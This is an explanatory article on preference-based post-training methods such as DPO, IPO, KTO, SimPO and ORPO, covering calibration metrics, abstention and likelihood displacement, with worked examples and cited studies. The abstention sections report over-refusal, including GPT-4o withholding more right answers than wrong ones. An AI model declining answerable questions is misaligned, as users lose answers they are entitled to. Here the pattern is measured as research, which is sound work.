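# Preference-based post-training for calibration and abstention in language models

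## What do accuracy, calibration and abstention mean for a language model?

Preference-based post-training methods adjust a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected by a person or an automatic rule. Developers adopted these methods mainly to make chatbots more helpful. Researchers have since applied them to a narrower problem, the tendency of language models to give wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones. Training could reduce this problem by making the model right more often, by bringing its confidence closer to its accuracy (calibration), or by leading it to decline questions it would get wrong (abstention).

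Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and most of the facts a model can recall come from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which training on human preferences comes next, followed more recently by training on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores responses and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate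 reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Token confidence, stated confidence and the decision to answer

Token confidence is the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer. It is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the model's raw scores for the letters A to D, convert them into probabilities that add up to one, and record the highest. Free text is harder, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the average probability of its tokens partly measures how fluent the sentence is. A common substitute is to sample ten answers from the model and count how often the most frequent one appears.

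Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "73%" or "probably". The model generates those words as it generates any others, and nothing in the mechanism ties them to the token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues found that models favour multiples of five when stating a percentage.

Whether a language model answers or abstains depends on how confident it is and how confident it must be to answer.

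Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured all three separately. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token confidence. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. Token and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other, but stated confidence predicted correctness less well. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) behaved as if it required about 77% token confidence before answering.

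The team also intervened directly on the decision whether to answer by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. From one extreme of this intervention to the other, abstention fell from 66.5% of questions to 7.0%, while accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. A model can therefore become far more willing to answer with little change in how reliable its answers are.

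Training can also affect token confidence and stated confidence differently. Terranova and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions across 23 variants from five model families. Instruction tuning generally made token confidence better at telling right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated, and it improved the calibration of stated confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found a similar difference in the early RLHF chatbots. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.140 for confidence estimated from repeated samples.

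The two studies disagree about which signal is more trustworthy. Terranova and colleagues rank token confidence first and stated percentages last. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the test format, since their ranking is based on multiple-choice questions, while Tian and colleagues used free-form answers. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options, verbal hedges such as "probably" did slightly better than token probabilities, but both did very poorly, with average gaps of 0.490 and 0.537 respectively.

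A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones but were worse calibrated.

### Measuring confidence

Take a model that answers ten questions, gets six right and states 90% confidence every time. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) generalises that subtraction to models whose confidence varies. The evaluator sorts N answers into B bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

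$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) the share of them that are right, and conf(b) their average confidence. For the ten-question model every answer falls into one bin, and the ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30.

If the same model stated 60% confidence on every question, it would have a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that labels every picture in a set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad as "cat" with 70% confidence, and so also has an ECE of zero. ECE has smaller defects too. Its value depends on the number of bins, and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a uniformly confident model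 can look well calibrated when accuracy is high.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model can score 1 even if its confidence levels are all far too high.

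The Brier score responds to both faults. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer i and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The table applies the measures to three versions of the ten-question model, all with six right answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
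|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right, 60% on the four wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 0.15 |

The model that states 60% for every answer has the best ECE of the three. But the model in the last row is more useful for deciding which answers to use, because a cut-off at 75% removes every error. Its miscalibration is also easier to fix. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number before converting them into probabilities. This can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a value of 4.1 for GPT-4o, which means that the uncorrected probabilities were far too extreme. After the correction, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. They treat AUROC as unaffected by the rescaling, which is exactly true when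 there are two options and approximately true when there are more.

Papers sometimes use the same name for different metrics, which makes some published numbers hard to compare. Tian and colleagues describe an ECE that averages the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, and their "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses "AUC" to mean AUROC.

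### Measuring abstention

Suppose the model now abstains on four of the ten questions, three of which it would have got wrong. It answers the other six and gets five right. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Selective risk, the error rate among the answered questions, is 1 in 6, down from 4 in 10. Accuracy over all ten questions falls from 60% to 50%, because the model also withheld one answer that would have been right, which is an over-refusal.

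The ECE also falls, from 30 points to about 7. The model's stated confidence is still 90%, but it is now right on 83% of the six questions it answers. A calibration figure computed only on answered questions can therefore improve through abstention alone.

The formal definitions come from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Let g(x) be 1 when the model answers question x and 0 when it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

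$$\text{coverage}=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell\cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

In their method, g is a threshold on confidence. The model answers if its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Their image classifier was right on 93.5% of pictures when it had to label everything. With the threshold set for an error of at most 1%, it labelled 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. Selective risk means little without coverage, since a model can reach a very low risk by answering almost nothing, so a fair comparison between two models requires equal coverage.

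Over-refusal is harder to count because the evaluator must know what the model would have answered, which takes a second run without the option to abstain. Some researchers use a looser measure instead. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention research, lists an over-conservativeness score that counts every abstention on an answerable question, even if the model would have answered it wrongly. The ten-question model would score 40% on this measure, although it made only one over-refusal.

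In the GPT-4o experiment, the model got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Accuracy among the answered questions rose modestly to 69.1%, but the model lost more right answers than it avoided wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it gave 337 fewer right answers and 229 fewer wrong ones. These are net figures, since some of the model's choices changed between the runs. Abstaining on 566 questions at random would have removed about 361 right answers, only slightly more. The prompt also encouraged caution by saying that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Still, an AUROC of 0.90 means that token confidence was a much better guide to which answers to withhold than the model's decisions were.

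Whether abstention counts as an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and accuracy scores the two the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made nearly three times as many errors.

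*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its net score amounts to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the ten-question model's score rises from 20 to 40 when it starts to abstain. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which differs from selective risk because it is wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. With abstention, the ten-question model's hallucination rate falls from 100% to 20%, while its selective risk falls from 40% to 17%.

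Accuracy and abstention remain separate in the strongest current models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the benchmark current in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79% and on net score with 67. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third at 8%. A model that knows very little can still do well on this measure because it covers only how the model responds when it does not know the answer.

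### Questions a model cannot answer and questions nobody can

Every question so far has had a right answer. A model that abstains on the birthplace of an obscure chemist does so because it doesn't know the answer, and a better-informed model should answer. Other questions can't be answered by anyone. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and who states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Medical knowledge can't make up for the missing weight, so the useful reply is to ask for it.

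Their benchmark sorts such questions into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since pretraining, matters of opinion, missing background facts, and unclear user intent. The line between these questions and ones the model simply lacks the knowledge to answer is not always clear. A model with older training data can't answer a question about last week's election, though anyone who reads the news can. Their definition of abstention is broad and includes replies that answer part of the question and flag the rest.

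The distinction affects both scoring and training data. On a question that nobody can answer, abstaining is correct for every model, so over-refusal cannot occur and the natural measure is the share of such questions on which the model abstains. On a question of fact, the correct behaviour depends on the model and can change during training. Wang and colleagues built test sets from questions that one saved version of a model gets right and another gets wrong. For Marin 8B, an open model, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, confidence based on the probability of the model's own answer had an AUROC of 0.886 over all questions and 0.760 on these contested ones. Some of the higher score therefore comes from questions that are easy or hard for every version of the model, which makes it a weaker measure of what a particular version knows.

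Models may also abstain because a request is harmful. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the correct answer but refuse because of what a person could do with it. Wen and colleagues treat this as a third reason to abstain, alongside the question and the model's knowledge. Some of the formulas they collect appear under different names in research on harmful requests and on missing knowledge. Their over-conservativeness score, for instance, is also used to count refusals on safe prompts. A published "refusal rate" may therefore measure either kind of abstention. The concern here is only abstention for lack of knowledge or information.

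## How does preference training work without reinforcement learning?

DPO pursues the same goal as RLHF, but one formula replaces most of the machinery. In RLHF, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the SFT model, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that fits those choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

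$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The predicted probability that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a response that scores 1 higher, and 88% for one that scores 2 higher.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of that field) writes new responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. But the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a language model that moves too far from such text can earn high scores with bad responses. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model:

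$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses the trained model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for divergence from the reference model.

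*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. For factual questions, developers can use an answer key instead of annotators to mark the correct response as chosen, without changing the mathematics.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. To find it, write the penalty out as an average and divide everything by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation (the formula leaves out the prompt x for brevity):

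$$\min_{\pi}\; E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. These scaled values do not add up to one, so they have to be divided by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The division adds a term that does not depend on π and so does not affect the solution. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the rescaled reference model, which reaches its minimum only when the two are equal. The best possible model is therefore

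$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them 60% and 40%, and A's reward is higher by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4, and A's probability rises to 92%. With β = 1, it rises only to 65%. The formula does not take into account how often A is correct.

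The solution is not yet a training method, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. But the equation can be read in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

This expression can go into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same term β log Z(x), so the term cancels. The incomputable sum is gone, and the probability of a human choice now depends only on the two language models. The last step is to replace the ideal model π* with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For one preference pair, the loss is

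$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\Delta_w-\Delta_l$$

where m is the margin. $\Delta_w$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected response. The formula is the ordinary loss of a classifier that has to say which of two responses is the chosen one. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, writes it in four lines of code.

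### What the gradient and beta do

Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is 0.5 at the start, when the trained model equals the reference model and the margin m is zero. It approaches 1 for pairs the model orders wrongly and 0 for pairs with a large positive margin, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

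Beta determines how large a margin the data justify. If a share p of annotators prefer one response to another, the loss is lowest where σ(βm) = p, that is, at

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. With 75% agreement, for example, the best margin is about 11 for β = 0.1 and 2.2 for β = 0.5.

If all annotators agree, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. An answer key produces this kind of data because the correct answer wins every comparison. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps then limit the margin, and beta does so only indirectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, argue that DPO tends to overfit because its constraint holds only at the ideal solution, whereas PPO applies the KL penalty throughout training.

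DPO can also leave a wrong order in place, because the margin measures change from the reference model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *KTO* that the ideal DPO model may still favour the response that most annotators rejected. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and β = 0.1, the best margin is about 4, which multiplies the odds of that response over the other by about 58. If the reference model gave the less popular response 100 times the probability of the other, the less popular response remains more likely after training.

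### How a chosen response can become less likely

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-probability is a sum and is usually a fairly large negative number. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10. After some training with β = 0.1, the chosen response stands at −13 and the rejected one at −20. The margin is

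$$m=(-13+12)-(-20+10)=-1+10=9$$

and the loss falls from log 2 ≈ 0.693 to −log σ(0.9) ≈ 0.341. By DPO's measure this is good progress, yet both responses became less likely. The chosen one has only 37% of its original probability.

The loss would be the same if the rejected response had stayed at −10 and the chosen one had risen from −12 to −3. The model would then write the chosen response about 5% of the time, compared with about twice in a million in the first case. DPO constrains only the relative probability of the two responses. Token confidence is an absolute probability, so you can't tell from a falling DPO loss alone whether confidence in the correct answer has gone up or down.

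This happens in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and reproduced it in almost the simplest possible setting. They used DPO to train each of three small open models on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement and called for a single-token answer. In every setting, the probability of the chosen token dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability of answering "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs.

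Probabilities add up to one, so when the chosen response loses probability, other responses must gain it. In the Llama case, much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes", which is harmless. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, even though the model learned the preference.

The explanation lies in how much the two responses share. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, show that in a small DPO step the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

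$$\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

The first term is how much the update raises the chosen response directly. The second is how much lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, and it grows with the overlap between the two gradients. If $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, the chosen response changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it becomes less likely. The rejected response changes by 1.2 − 4 = −2.8, so the margin still grows. Factual preference pairs may well be prone to this, because a right and a wrong answer often differ by a single name or date.

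One remedy is to add an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Razin and colleagues found that it worked better to remove the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations. They tested this on refusals of unsafe prompts, where preference training had cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% even though the chosen responses were refusals. Chen and colleagues rescale the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one during training, so that the drag on the chosen response no longer dominates. This raised the average benchmark score of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.3 to 36.4, but most other losses reached about 36 without the correction, so it mainly fixed a training run that had failed. On Qwen2.5-7B the gain was half a point.

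### Four other losses

Many variants of DPO change one part of the formula. Four of them matter for confidence because they differ in what they hold fixed.

**Identity preference optimisation (IPO)** gives the margin a finite target. In the notation of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

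where τ plays the part of beta. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the derivation does without the Bradley–Terry model. A margin above the target raises the loss again, so training pulls it back even when the annotators are unanimous.

IPO should therefore restrain the growth of confidence, to a degree that depends on τ. In the two-answer example above, where the reference model gives the chosen answer 60%, τ = 1 sets a target of 0.5 and raises that probability to 71%. With τ = 0.1, the target is 5 and the probability rises to 99.6%. The target must be large enough to reverse the order when the reference model ranks the wrong answer first, which limits how high τ can be set. IPO also shares DPO's main gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio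 between the two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too.

**Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO)** needs no pairs. Each response carries a label, good or bad, and the loss depends on its own log-ratio $r_\theta=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta-z_0))\bigr] & \text{if good}\\ \lambda_U\bigl[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r_\theta))\bigr] & \text{if bad}\end{cases}$$

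The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ balance good and bad examples. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved overall. The training program computes it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If the model makes everything in the training data more likely, $z_0$ rises too, and the good examples gain nothing.

KTO suits factual questions because each answer can be judged right or wrong on its own. When a correct answer loses probability, its own loss term rises, which should offer some protection against displacement. But Ethayarajh and colleagues report that good and bad responses both lose probability if the learning rate is too high. The gradient on a response also shrinks when its log-ratio is far from $z_0$ in either direction. This should slow the growth of confidence in answers the model has already learned. However, a wrong answer whose probability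 has risen far above its starting point also gets little correction, whereas DPO weights badly ordered pairs most heavily.

**Simple preference optimisation (SimPO)** drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, compare the average log-probability per token, where |y| is the number of tokens in a response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

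The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. Dividing by length matters because a longer text nearly always has a lower total log-probability. Without the division, the model learned to write long, repetitive responses.

Meng and colleagues developed SimPO because of a mismatch in DPO. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO had ordered correctly by its own measure, the chosen response still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO acts directly on that average, which is a common measure of token confidence, so it should change token confidence more directly than DPO does. But only the learning rate and the variety of the data keep the model near its starting point. A larger γ lowered the average log-probability of chosen responses, and Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between separating chosen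 from rejected responses and keeping probabilities well calibrated.

**Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO)** combines SFT and preference training in one stage, again without a reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of SFT. They trained a small model only on chosen responses and found that the rejected ones became more likely too, since nothing in the SFT loss penalises them. Their loss adds a penalty:

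$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

P(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger runs. The SFT term dominates and keeps the chosen response likely, but it also pushes the probability of every chosen answer towards 1, whether or not the model had any knowledge to support it.

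The table applies all five losses to the worked example, in which the chosen response's log-probability fell from −12 to −13 and the rejected one's from −10 to −20. The calculations use assumed lengths of 12 tokens for the chosen response and 20 for the rejected one, with KTO's weights set to 1 and its reference point set to zero.

| Method | Settings | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
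| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IPO | τ = 0.1 | 25 | 16 |
| KTO, chosen response | β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| KTO, rejected response | β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| SimPO | β = 2, γ = 1 | 2.13 | 1.44 |
| ORPO | λ = 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.16 |

Under DPO, the change is a clear improvement. Under IPO, the margin of 9 exceeds the target of 5, so further training would shrink it. SimPO's loss falls but stays high because the chosen response still has a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one (−1.08 against −1.00). ORPO's loss rises because the increase in the SFT term outweighs the gain from suppressing the rejected response.

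### What "lightweight" saves

Papers often call DPO lightweight. Its main simplification is that it has fewer components than RLHF. RLHF trains a reward model and then generates text throughout the reinforcement learning stage, which is slow because a language model writes one token at a time. DPO only computes the probabilities of existing texts, and it can process all the tokens of a response at once. It also has less to tune, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF, has a reputation for instability.

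DPO still needs the reference model's probabilities. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a second copy takes 70 to 140 gigabytes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Estimates of how much removing this copy saves vary. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO used about 10% less memory and 20% less running time than a standard DPO program on eight H100 processors. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can also compute its probabilities once and store them, which reduces peak memory by about 50%, according to Lambert's lecture. The estimates probably differ because the set-ups do. In full training, gradients and optimiser data take several times as much memory as the model's weights, so a second copy adds little. When few parameters are trainable, the copy is a much larger share of the total.

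Low-rank adapters (LoRA) create that second situation. They freeze the original weights and add to each large weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, so the same copy can serve as the reference. A variant, QLoRA, also compresses the frozen weights. With adapters, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a standard preference dataset in about 11 hours on workstation-class graphics cards. The loss in quality can be small. In a KTO run on Llama-3 8B, Ethayarajh and colleagues got 60.0% on a test of school mathematics with adapters and 60.2% with full training.

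These savings put preference training within reach of university groups, which is one reason so many experiments on calibration and abstention use DPO and models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest developers have less need to economise. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better ones. DPO is still one stage of training for several recent open models, including Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2.

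### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

The drawback of this simplicity is that the developer fixes the data before training starts. In the original recipe, the pairs come from the reference model. Meng and colleagues, for example, sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. Many projects instead reuse public datasets that other models wrote. In both cases, the trained model moves away from the data as it learns. Researchers call training on fixed data offline training, in contrast to online methods such as PPO, which learn from responses the current model has just written.

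Offline training can only correct errors that appear in the pairs. If the model starts to favour a new wrong answer, perhaps one that gained probability through displacement, no pair lowers that answer's probability. Raheja and Pochhi report a related theoretical result that offline methods are sure to reach the best model only if their data cover the responses of every model they might pass through, whereas online methods need data that cover only the best model's responses.

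The problem is particularly troublesome for abstention. A pair that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer reflects what the model knew when the developer built the dataset. If training changes which questions the model can answer, some of these pairs will train it to abstain on questions it now gets right.

Researchers have not settled how closely the preference pairs must match the model's own responses. Lambert reports that including some of those responses helps, but also cites later work suggesting that the quality gap within a pair matters more than where the responses came from. The Olmo 3 developers used such a gap, which Lambert illustrates with chosen responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That evidence concerns general quality, and the match probably matters more for calibration and abstention.

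In iterative DPO, the developer trains on one batch of pairs, samples new responses from the updated model, labels them, and trains again, usually for a few rounds. Online DPO creates new pairs throughout training. Both keep the simple DPO loss and avoid policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. Unlike DPO on fixed pairs, however, they have to generate new responses and need a fast enough way to label them, such as a reward model, another language model or an answer key. Hybrid methods avoid some of this work. Raheja and Pochhi describe one that applies the DPO loss to fixed pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only to measure the KL penalty.

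Some iterative recipes also replace the reference model with the latest version after each round. This resets the margin to zero, so beta limits the movement within a round, but nothing in the loss limits the total across rounds. For example, three rounds that each reach a margin of 5 on the same pair add up to a margin of 15 relative to the original model, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 3.3 million.

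## Does preference training make answers more accurate?

Preference training can raise a model's test score in three ways. The model may learn something new, it may use what it already knows more reliably, or it may start to write its answers in the form that the scoring program expects. Higher accuracy in a results table does not show which of these happened.

Two checks help separate them. Scoring the same responses strictly and then leniently shows how much of a gain comes from format, and asking each question several times shows how much comes from consistency. Pass@4 is the share of questions a model gets right at least once in four attempts, and pass^4 is the share it gets right all four times. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on any attempt at any question. Its pass@4 is then 97% and its pass^4 is 13%. If training raises the chance to 90%, pass@4 rises only slightly,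 to nearly 100%, but pass^4 rises to 66%. A large rise in pass^4 with little change in pass@4 therefore suggests better use of existing knowledge. This check is weaker on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

### Model size and answer format

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same code and data pipeline, changing mainly the loss. The task was GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. The SFT runs used the benchmark's solutions, and the preference runs used pairs of the model's own attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

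| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT is the most accurate of these methods and SimPO the least, though an online reinforcement learning method scored higher than SFT, at 58.0%. At 7 billion parameters the order reverses, with SimPO first and SFT less than a point above the untrained model.

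The 3B column looks like a mistake, since a 3B model should not do worse than a 1.5B one. The cause is the scoring. These figures come from strict scoring, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. Flexible scoring also picks up answers written in other ways. Li reports both for an earlier set of runs:

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
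| 3B DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SFT raised the 3B model's score by 7 points under strict scoring but lowered it by nearly 19 points under flexible scoring, and DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score by even more. At 7B, DPO has the highest flexible score, and SimPO is less than a point above SFT. SimPO's lead at that size therefore comes from formatting, while most of DPO's advantage over SFT remains under flexible scoring. Flexible scoring is also an imperfect measure of mathematical ability. SimPO scored lower on it than on strict scoring, presumably because the program sometimes picked the wrong number out of a correctly formatted response. At 1.5B, the two scores differ by less than 1.5 points for every method, so format doesn't explain why SFT leads there.

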